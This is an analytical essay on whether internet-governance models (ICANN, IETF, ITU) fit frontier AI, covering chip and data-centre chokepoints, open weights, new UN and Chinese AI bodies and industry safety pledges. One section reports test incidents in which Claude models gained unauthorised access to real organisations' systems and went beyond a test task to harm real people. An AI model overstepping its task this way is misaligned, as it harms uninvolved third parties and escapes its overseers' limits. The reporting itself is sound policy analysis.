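A few companies can also come to dominate the internet without controlling any of its institutions. Email runs on open standards, and anyone can set up a mail server. But large providers filter spam partly by the sender's reputation, so mail from a small, unknown server often ends up in the junk folder. Many organizations instead pay Google or Microsoft to host their email, and these companies then see more mail and can build better filters.

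Mark Nottingham examines this pattern in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), published as RFC 9518. An open standard allows competitors to enter a market, but it cannot give them customers, money or a good reputation. It also cannot force a company to connect with its rivals. WhatsApp, for example, built its service on a version of XMPP, an open standard designed to let different providers exchange messages, but kept its network closed.

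Security also pushes websites toward a few large companies. A small site cannot absorb a flood of hostile traffic, so it hires a company that can. Cloudflare, one of the largest, handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, though no standard requires them to use it. When an oversized file crashed its software on November 18, 2025, ChatGPT, X and many other services failed for hours.

Nottingham doubts that standards bodies can do much about this on their own. They can design protocols that make it easier to switch providers, but only a government can break up a company or force it to do business with competitors.

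### Are intergovernmental bodies any better?

Defenders of ICANN and the IETF reply that critics compare them with an ideal, when the realistic alternative is usually a body of governments, which also excludes people. Only states can vote at the ITU, and a council of 48 elected states runs it between major conferences, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026). Mauritius is on the council. A network operator in Mauritius can vote at AFRINIC but would have to persuade a minister to raise its concerns at the ITU.

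Two bodies founded in July 2026 support the defenders' argument. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, and 29 countries signed its treaty, which gives non-state groups no role. The ITU set up a commission on AI whose members include presidents, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. DENIC noted that the commission has no members from civil society. Companies can also work through governments, as Huawei did with New IP.

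The ITU compares favorably with the multistakeholder bodies in some respects. African states hold more than a quarter of the votes at the ITU, while African applicants filed 1% of the applications for new top-level domains. A vote helps people only if their government uses it on their behalf, and a small delegation may struggle to follow a technical negotiation. But a vote costs far less than the $227,000 fee to apply for a domain, and richer members can't outbid poorer ones for it.

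Leibovitch considered alternatives besides ICANN and the ITU, including NETmundial, where each group had its own microphone, and aviation, where governments and airlines have separate organizations that depend on each other. He even preferred the IETF's practice of humming to gauge consensus. AFRINIC might have been harder to paralyze if a government had backed it, though governments would then have had more say over who gets addresses. The defenders' reply is a good reason not to hand ICANN's work to the ITU, but it does not justify letting registries and registrars block the policies that bind them.

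## Does AI meet the conditions that made the internet model work?

Companies and volunteers have kept the internet's names, addresses and protocols working for decades, despite slow security fixes and unequal influence. Besides open meetings, six conditions made this easier, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

| Condition | The internet | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users gain by following the same rules | Yes for protocols, less so for security | Yes for messages between AI agents, mostly no for safety |
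| One shared resource gives the rule-maker a lever | The root zone | Nothing equivalent; chips and data centers come closest |
| A leading government is willing to give up control | The US was, after 18 years | Little sign of it |
| Failures can be repaired | Usually | Often, until someone has downloaded the model |
| Technical knowledge is open | Drafts and objections are public | Partly; leading developers keep their methods secret |
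| Many parties build the technology | Tens of thousands of networks | About five at the front, more a few months behind |

### An "IETF for AI"

Vint Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP and is now a vice president at Google, thinks AI should copy the internet fairly closely. He and Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson argue for this in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, a blog post for *Communications of the ACM*. They compare AI today to networking in the 1990s, when several sets of standards competed and TCP/IP won because it was simple and worked with everything.

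Supporters of an internet-style model for AI want a basic common interface that lets models, tools and agents from different companies work together. They would divide AI systems into layers, with models at the bottom, agents that reason and coordinate in the middle, and applications on top. Engineers could then improve one layer without rebuilding the others. An "IETF for AI" would write the standards in public, and neutral registries would track model and agent identifiers, much as the regional internet registries track IP addresses.

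The internet model suits AI agents well. When one company's purchasing agent orders from another company's sales agent, both companies benefit from a shared message format, and each agent needs a unique identifier. Network operators had the same reasons to adopt the IETF's protocols, and a registry of agents could be as clerical as the IANA functions.

The plan is much less suited to safety. Chris McElroy, a search-engine consultant, asked in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* whether technical governance is relevant if OpenAI, Google and Meta can function without interoperability standards. A chatbot loses nothing by being incompatible with its rivals. Like route filters, safety checks mostly benefit people other than those who run them. Developers have selfish reasons to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, but those reasons are weaker when the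 agent harms a stranger.

Cerf and Tatipamula also want AI systems to recover from failure as TCP does, and they suggest backup agents and systems that degrade gradually. TCP can recover because the receiving computer acknowledges the data that arrives, so the sender can detect what is missing and resend it. But when a model gives a plausible wrong answer, often nothing signals the error, so a backup agent may not take over when it should.

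### Mok's case against the comparison

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford and a trustee of the Internet Society, replied to McElroy's article with *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, published in CircleID. Using a Chinese saying, Mok attributes the success of internet governance to the right time, the right place and the right people. An academic network was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over its administration, and engineers such as Cerf and Postel had been debating for years how to run it.

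Mok also thinks the internet was unusually easy to build an institution around. Whoever keeps the single record of domain names can charge for each name, and those fees also pay for ICANN's open meetings and training for newcomers. AI has no such record, and Mok writes that most people see it as just an application that runs on the internet. He asks whether any sane person wants "one world, one AI." Users and governments want more competing models to choose from, and many countries regard "AI sovereignty" as a way to protect their autonomy and languages.

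His point about fees is strong. A registry of agent identifiers might cover its costs with fees, but a body that wrote safety rules would need donations, a levy on developers or money from governments, and whoever paid would gain some influence over it. The argument about "one AI" is weaker. A country can want its own models and still want developers everywhere to keep their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Countries already have competing airlines that follow common safety rules.

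Mok accepts some lessons from the internet. He wants decisions to come from the bottom up and power to be shared, but he thinks AI starts in a worse position than the internet did, because companies and governments are already in charge and nothing is left for civil society.

### Looking for AI's root zone

ICANN can impose terms on a registry because a top-level domain is of little use outside the root zone. In comments under McElroy's article, Mark Datysgeld wrote that AI has no equivalent, since anyone can copy a published model, retrain it and run it independently. He suggested looking for chokepoints in the supply of computing power, the platforms that distribute AI and the rules companies must follow, but doubted that any of them would be strong enough.

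Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate for a central point of control, but no single company sells all of them. At the end of 2025, Google held more AI computing power than any other company, mainly because of chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The supply chain is more concentrated at earlier stages. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips that Nvidia, Google and AMD design, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines for printing their finest features. Since 2022, the United States has used its influence over this supply chain to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

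Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. It separately estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. The US government could therefore do a great deal with export controls, but they do not restrain the American developers who use most of the chips.

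Control over chips also gives a different kind of leverage from control over the root zone. A chip keeps working after the buyer breaks a promise, so the seller can only threaten to withhold future chips. Registries have a reason to stay in the root zone because leaving would cut them off from their own customers, whereas companies under export controls have a strong incentive to smuggle chips.

Data centers come closer, because their owners can switch off a system that is already running. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI found that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. If those companies required their customers to pass a safety test, a developer that refused would have trouble finding enough computing power elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's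 AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

ICANN does not compete with the registries it contracts with, but the big data center owners would be policing themselves or companies they profit from. Google and Meta train frontier models in their own data centers, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in developers that rent from them. These companies are all American, so the US government could order them to cut off a customer. Other governments have reason to worry about that, just as they worried about who could delete their domains.

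A government can also decide who sells AI in its territory. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the largest models and allows the European Commission to have a model withdrawn from the EU market. A developer with many European customers has good reason to comply. But controlling market access gives a government less influence over companies that care less about its market, and it does not stop anyone from training a dangerous model elsewhere.

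None of these controls works on a model that people have already downloaded. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Datysgeld wrote that an ordinary graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory was enough for a wide range of legal and illegal tasks, and that copies of the weights were on hard drives all over the world. He is right about existing models, but training the next frontier model still takes an enormous data center, so control over computing power could slow the arrival of new capabilities even if it can't recall old ones.

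### Whether a leading government would let go

Mok lists a willing US government among the internet's advantages. That is true, but it overstates how willing the government was. It gave up its oversight role 16 years after its own deadline, and that role was mostly a formality.

The US government has no comparable contract over AI that it could let expire. It paid for the early internet, but private companies built and own today's frontier models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the share of AI supercomputing power held by governments and universities had shrunk. To give up control over AI, the government would have to accept outside limits on its export policy, its military's use of AI or what it lets American companies build.

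It has shown little interest in doing so. Mok describes the Trump administration as "all in" on AI and says its policy started a global race in which innovation comes before safeguards. A government that thinks it is in a race has a reason to avoid commitments that would limit what it can do. Mok expects no better from China, where he thinks the state uses policy to capture companies rather than the other way around.

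The US government might change its mind if unilateral control of AI became a liability, as it did with the root zone. This could happen if an accident frightened American voters or if allies refused to buy American models. But the US could give up the root zone without losing any military or economic advantage, and that seems unlikely to be true of AI.

### When something goes wrong

Internet engineers can often fix a failure after it happens. In 2026, AI models entered real computer systems during security tests, and AI companies had to find out how well they could fix the failures afterward.

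In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and why the search missed others. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It notified everyone affected.

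The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in a separate test, in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, as was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

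The testers could repair these failures in ordinary ways, such as correcting a setting or turning off internet access, and the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic normally applies. But the company took about seven months to discover the January incident, and the owners of the systems had never agreed to be part of a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the failures to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, neither of which can be patched quickly.

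A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, restrict it or take it offline. Once the weights are public, no lab can enforce a safeguard, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* pointed out. The article describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially harmful biology tasks it was given. If Z.ai released a safer version, anyone who preferred the old one could keep using it.

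AI is also making it riskier to fix the internet's software. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before most users receive it, and anyone can study the fix to work out what was wrong, though this used to take a skilled person a lot of time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a later model from Z.ai, used such fixes to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Without human help, it built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers ran the test offline and could not get the same result with Chrome.

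The repair system has held up so far, under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reviewed October's wave of serious flaws, including those in PHP. His best guess was that more people and money were going into patching, and he took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. That is plausible for software, but an update can't undo harms such as an engineered disease.

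### The cryptography dispute

The IETF's openness is practical as well as democratic, because outsiders who read a draft may find mistakes. AI developers also publish a lot of research, and open-weight models let outsiders examine the finished product. But Mok warns against confusing open weights with open standards. A developer can publish a model's weights without explaining how it made them or agreeing on anything with its competitors.

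A dispute in December 2026 showed why a developer might not want to be open. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies told the US government. On December 2, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

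Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm things down with a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when." *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies did not name an affected algorithm and will not publish their methods. They have also restricted access to the research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

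There was a good case for keeping the details secret. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and a published attack would help thieves and spies in the meantime. Users also don't need to know the attack to protect themselves. NIST, the US standards agency, has already published post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics meant to resist quantum computers. The companies said the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to them by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

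But because of the secrecy, no one else could judge how urgent the problem was. When the US government issued two notices with different tones, outside cryptographers could not check which was more accurate. Banks and foreign ministries had to decide how much to spend on switching early without knowing which of their systems were weak. The companies wrote in the joint statement that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them," but most of the people who make such attempts could not see this attempt.

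Others may soon find the same weaknesses anyway. The companies pointed out that AI is advancing quickly and that "American labs are not the only research labs." Uren (2026), a cybersecurity writer, had concluded in June that the Five Eyes intelligence allies no longer thought it possible to keep advanced hacking capabilities from hostile users.

Temporary secrecy was probably right here, and it has precedent on the internet, where researchers routinely keep a flaw secret until the software's maintainers have a fix, as they tried to do with PHP. The bigger departure from internet practice was that two companies and one government decided what to tell people all over the world who rely on the same mathematics, and those people had no mailing list where they could object.

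### How concentrated is the frontier?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
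| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The best estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips. But the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI used only 10–15%, according to Epoch AI. Other companies therefore have a lot of capacity, at least in total.

An engineer can write an Internet-Draft on a laptop, and a small company can build a router that follows it. Few such engineers or companies could afford to work at the frontier of AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

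Many more developers are slightly behind. Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter, counted four substantial providers of closed models in a review of 2025, but described the open-weight field as far more crowded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

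The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates his estimate to October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

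Three months may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. Raschka also noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The cryptography findings came from unreleased models, so their secrecy could last longer than the gap between released models suggests.

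The number of these developers that a rule-maker has to cover depends on which models are dangerous. It may need to bind about five companies if a danger appears only at the frontier, but it may need to bind 20, including several in China, if the danger is still serious in models that are six months older.

Suppose a rule works only if every developer follows it, and each one independently complies with probability 0.95. The probability that all *n* of them comply is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

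- For 5 developers, 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.
- For 20 developers, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

With 20 developers, at least one will probably break the rule, even though each is very likely to follow it. To bring the probability that all 20 comply back up to 0.77, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.987. The internet rarely needs every network to comply, because each one that filters false routes helps a little even if others do not.

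Real developers do not decide independently. If they all watch one another and make the same choice, everyone complies 95% of the time and nobody complies the other 5%, whether there are 5 developers or 20. A race could lead to nobody complying, since a company that sees a rival skip a test has more reason to skip it too. Public inspections could have the opposite effect by assuring each company that its rivals are following the rule.

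The number of developers may also grow even if only a few remain at the frontier. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI discusses this threshold in a study of how many models will pass such limits. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above a fixed threshold. A regulator could raise the threshold to keep the number of regulated developers small, but the rules would then stop covering models that the regulator had considered dangerous a year or two earlier.

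Having few developers makes rules easier to enforce, but it also makes capture easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weakening a rule would save the industry $10 billion, divided equally, and that a successful lobbying campaign costs $1 billion. With 5 developers, each would save $2 billion, so any one of them would profit from funding the campaign alone. With 20, each would save only $500 million, so none would fund it alone. They could still share the cost, but they would have to agree on how to split it, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

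The rule-maker would also depend on those few companies for information. Any engineer at the IETF can test a large company's proposal, but outsiders can test a frontier developer's unreleased model only if the developer, or a government with power over it, grants access.

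## Is the dispute over centralization being repeated for AI?

Part of the dispute over who should govern the internet is being repeated for AI. The United States again opposes a larger role for the United Nations, and China and Russia again prefer organizations made up of states. But most of the European countries that sided with the United States in Dubai have backed the UN's first AI body, and several leading American companies have made international commitments that the US government has not. China has also founded its own new AI organization, whereas a separate organization for the internet's root zone would not have been useful.

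### A panel that advises and a dialogue that talks

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize existing research on AI's benefits and risks in a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive." The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. The Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI.

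The panel is modeled on the UN's climate panel, according to DENIC. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published its first report, a 50-page document, on July 1, 2026. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child protection. The main problem it raises is that AI develops faster than researchers can study it, so the evidence policymakers need before they act may come too late.

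The panel has this problem too, because its second report is not due until April 2027, and by then developers will have replaced many of the models covered in the first. It also cannot make companies hand over test results, so it knows only what developers choose to tell it about unreleased models.

The dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) describes the plan for a plenary meeting open to all kinds of participants, with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the panel's report, and discussions of AI's opportunities, unequal access to AI, safety, and human rights. The co-chairs had prepared the agenda in closed meetings with member states and public ones with everyone else.

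Groups other than governments could speak even in the high-level segment. Raman Jit Singh Chima, a director of the civil society network APC, which has member organizations active in more than 60 countries, gave a keynote there (APC, 2026). He said he was uneasy that diplomats were "still working hard on getting digital governance right" and were now under great pressure to design institutions for AI as well. He wanted them to learn from the World Summit and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) instead of treating AI as a blank slate.

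Attending the Geneva meeting was harder than getting permission to speak there. A week before it began, organizations had only recently learned whether their proposed side events had been accepted, and some participants from poorer countries needed a foundation or a nonprofit project to help pay for the trip.

The dialogue cannot adopt rules, and it ends with a summary from the co-chairs. According to DENIC, participants discussed testing, risks and standards, and a central demand was that humans keep the final decision in policing, health care, employment and military uses of AI. Military uses are outside the Assembly's mandate. Participants also complained that too many forums were discussing AI and called for a "dialogue of dialogues."

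The dialogue is similar to the IGF but has one advantage, since the panel gives participants a common account of the evidence to argue about.

### What the United States objects to

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" and said that AI governance was not something for the UN to dictate.

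The Trump administration had already complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that international bodies were promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct that did not fit American values, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for surveillance. The bodies it named included the UN, the ITU and also ICANN, which earlier American administrations had created and then defended for years. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He thought progress depended on the independence of nations, and he considered talk of existential risk an ideological distraction.

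Kratsios repeated the rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres defended the panel at the same summit, arguing that policy "cannot be built on guesswork," according to Common Dreams, an American news site.

"Centralized control" poorly describes a panel of 40 experts who write one summary a year. The American objection makes more sense as a worry that a finding by the panel could become the basis for a resolution and then a treaty, in negotiations where the United States has one vote out of 193. This has happened with internet policy, where Russia based a 2012 resolution in Dubai on paragraph 35 of the nonbinding 2005 Tunis Agenda.

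The administration accepts some international work on AI. It endorsed the New Delhi summit's voluntary declaration. President Trump also told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could help. The United States seems willing to cooperate when it leads or is not bound by the result, which was roughly its position on the root zone in 2005.

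### China's new organization

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and founded it in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed its nine-page treaty, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Venezuela and Serbia, and by the end of August the organization had 38 members, according to DENIC. No Western country has joined. The treaty gives no role to companies, engineers or civil society groups.

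WAICO's stated aim is AI that is "safe, fair, ethical, and beneficial to all humanity." In practice, it is supposed to help developing countries build their own AI infrastructure. DENIC mentions no power to inspect AI developers or impose rules on them, so for now WAICO looks more like a development agency than a regulator.

That may be why it attracted members so quickly. A country with no frontier developer has little to gain from a debate on how to test frontier models, but a lot from cheap computing power and trained engineers. Chinese companies that sell models and equipment would presumably gain customers too.

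By founding an organization, China also avoided the difficulty its side had in Dubai, because there was no hostile minority to persuade in Shanghai. The drawback is that WAICO's decisions will not apply to American developers.

The day after the founding, President Xi Jinping opened a large AI conference in the same city. He warned against monopolies in AI and said its development should be a symphony of cooperation, not one country's solo. Guterres also spoke there. He said that every nation needed a seat at the table and that the UN's Global Dialogue was already that table, politely implying to his hosts that he did not want WAICO to replace it.

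Commentators see WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica, a group of 25 states that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. Pax Silica has no rules on how developers should test their models. But its members include countries that make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them, and chips are among the closest things AI has to a root zone. Pax Silica therefore has more practical leverage than WAICO, though the United States uses the group to secure supplies and not to make AI safer.

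### The ITU's AI resolution

The ITU already had a resolution on AI, *Resolution 214* (2022), which the United States had helped to write. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski, delegates merged a proposal from the United States and Canada with a European one. The resolution tells the agency to keep studying how AI can make telecommunications more efficient, and to encourage networks that can support AI, "within its mandate and core competencies." It notes that UNESCO, the OECD and others are working on broader principles and standards. It does not mention governance, regulation or ethics.

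For the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026, the United States proposed changes that went much further than anyone else's. It wanted to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. Rutkowski called the other five proposals modest. They came from the African and European regional groups, the Arab states, Australia, and jointly from China, India and Vietnam.

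The change of name is puzzling. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that is far more capable than people, which phone companies do not need for routing calls. Read literally, the new wording would have made the resolution apply to very little. The drafters may have intended this, or they may just have preferred the grander word.

The ban had an understandable purpose, since the United States had some reason to think that the ITU, which had instructions to study AI in networks, was drifting into policy. The ITU's own *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups the agency's AI activities under three headings, one of which is "Standards and Policy." DENIC also found it unclear how the ITU's new AI commission relates to the UN's scientific panel. But a flat ban might also have stopped ITU staff from helping a small country's telecommunications regulator that asked for advice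 on AI, and that effect is harder to defend.

The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2026) argues against a wider ITU mandate. Its argument is good for domain names, because ICANN already coordinates them. It is much weaker for AI safety, where no comparable organization is in charge, so keeping the ITU out would not protect one.

The United States deliberately chose to use a resolution. Its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), filed in March, asked for no changes to the ITU's constitution and convention, and argued that governments could adjust the agency's direction more efficiently by other means. A resolution is easier to change than a treaty, but this also means governments could lift a ban at the next conference four years later.

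The text that delegates adopted is in the Final Acts, which are still closed to the public. The public summary in Gibson lists the agreed priorities for AI as secure and interoperable use, international standards and best practices for more efficient networks, and help for developing countries that need skills. These are close to the 2022 priorities, and the summary keeps the ordinary term "AI," so the United States probably did not get its new vocabulary. It is harder to guess what happened to the ban. The summary does not mention AI governance or ethics, which is equally consistent with delegates adopting the ban, rejecting it or avoiding the subject.

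The United States did well in the Doha elections. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, ran unopposed for a second term as secretary-general of the ITU, so an American still leads the agency whose AI work the United States wanted to restrict. Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated the Zimbabwean head of the development bureau, and the other three top posts went to officials from Bahrain, Japan and France. China won seats on the ITU's council and its radio board, while Russia won no seats on either.

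In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026), a former American official who managed the end of the ICANN contract, reads these election results as a sign that open battles over internet governance are fading. She also observes that Europe and the Trump administration still cooperate at the ITU despite their other disagreements. The elections support her second point better than her first, because Russia's group was asking for a new telecommunications treaty conference that same month. The elections also left African countries without a top post, which may make an organization in Shanghai more appealing to them.

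### A call from Paris and a deadline from the Secretary-General

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, according to The Next Web. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them. They promised outside testing of AI models "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk.

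The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta had about 42% of the computing power that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Shared alerts could still be useful without them, because a warning about a dangerous flaw helps everyone who receives it. The promise of testing is weaker, because a company that waits for outside testers gives its rivals time to catch up, and the words "where appropriate" make it easy to avoid testing.

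France had tried this approach before. President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at the IGF in November 2018. About 50 governments supported it at the start, along with hundreds of companies and nonprofits. The United States stayed out at first but joined three years later, under a different president, so it may eventually join the new call too. But the new call started with only six governments, and the earlier one never became binding.

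On November 23, Guterres called on countries to go beyond voluntary promises and develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Of the ideas under discussion in late 2026, this came closest to a central authority. It could still be fairly distributed if governments share the oversight among several bodies instead of giving it to one new body.

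The timetable is very optimistic. Governments spent more than three years on the World Summit's texts, which were only political commitments. The dialogue will meet only once before the deadline, in New York in May 2027, and is not a forum for negotiation, so the General Assembly would have to open separate talks. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, so he will not be in office to push for them. Even if the framework were ready on time, a US refusal would put most of the leading developers out of its reach.

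### Who has moved since 2005 and 2012

| Governments | Internet talks, 2003–2005 | Dubai treaty, 2012 | AI, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kept its role in the root zone | Refused to sign | Voted against the UN panel; launched Pax Silica |
| Most of Europe | Sided with the US until late 2005 | Refused to sign | Voted for the UN panel; stayed out of WAICO |
| China and Russia | Wanted more authority for governments | Signed | Voted for the UN panel; joined WAICO |
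| Brazil and South Africa | Wanted an intergovernmental body | Signed | Joined WAICO |
| Kenya | Not prominent | Declined to sign | Joined WAICO; host of the 2026 IGF |

The positions of the United States, China and Russia have changed the least. Europe still resists new powers for the ITU over the internet but supports new UN bodies for AI. These positions are consistent if the aim is to protect institutions that work. European governments had ICANN and the IETF to defend in 2012, but AI has no comparable institutions.

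Countries in the middle are now harder to assign to a side. Kenya declined to sign the Dubai treaty but was among the first to sign the WAICO treaty. India also rejected the Dubai treaty, and in 2026 it joined Pax Silica and then filed a joint proposal with China on Resolution 214. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed in Dubai and have since joined Pax Silica, and the Emirates had even supported the joint draft with Russia and China. For these governments, access to chips probably matters more than the old argument about states and stakeholders.

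American industry's position has also changed. In 2012, its trade association and the American delegation made almost the same case against the ITU. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a call that the US government did not sign, and executives from Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia joined the ITU's AI commission. DENIC reported that in July, 1,384 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI research. The employees spoke for themselves, not their employers, but the government can no longer claim that everyone who builds the technology shares its view.

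The biggest change is that rival blocs can now build separate institutions. Governments that disliked ICANN had to fight over a single root zone, but two or three organizations can govern AI without breaking anything. A government that cannot win in one forum can found its own instead of looking for another.

"Centralized or distributed" is a misleading way to describe the new dispute. WAICO is multilateral, but it makes AI governance as a whole more distributed by adding another organization to a crowded field. AI governance could end up with many bodies that give very little role to anyone but governments, a combination neither side asked for in Tunis.

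A deadlock over AI would also have different effects from the one in 2005, which left a working root zone in place. If governments fail to agree on AI, the United States keeps its freedom to act, but no shared system keeps everyone safe in the meantime.

### Does the World Summit teach the right lessons?

Pielemeier and colleagues think the UN's AI dialogue should learn from the World Summit to avoid repeating its mistakes. Two of them work for the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression and privacy in the technology industry, and the third works at a law university in Delhi. They credit the summit with including a wide range of groups, taking poor countries' priorities seriously, and treating internet access as a matter of prices, skills and local content as well as cables.

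The first AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, were small and dominated by rich countries and technology companies. The Paris summit in 2025 included more civil society groups, but most were American or European. Only the New Delhi summit drew people from all over the world. The UN was late to AI, but it reached a broad public faster than the summits did, and the Internet Governance Forum's network of national forums could help it reach people who don't attend meetings in Geneva.

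The paper is less convincing when it praises the summit for what it avoided. It argues that the summit succeeded partly because it did not pursue a global treaty or centralize rule-making, and left room to discuss the roles of governments and others without deciding them. But several governments wanted central rule-making and failed to get it, so the outcome was more a deadlock than a deliberate choice. Governments also did assign the roles, in paragraph 35. The summit could decide so little because engineers and companies had already built a working system, so its outcome is weak evidence about whether light regulation suits AI, whose safety rules nobody has written yet.

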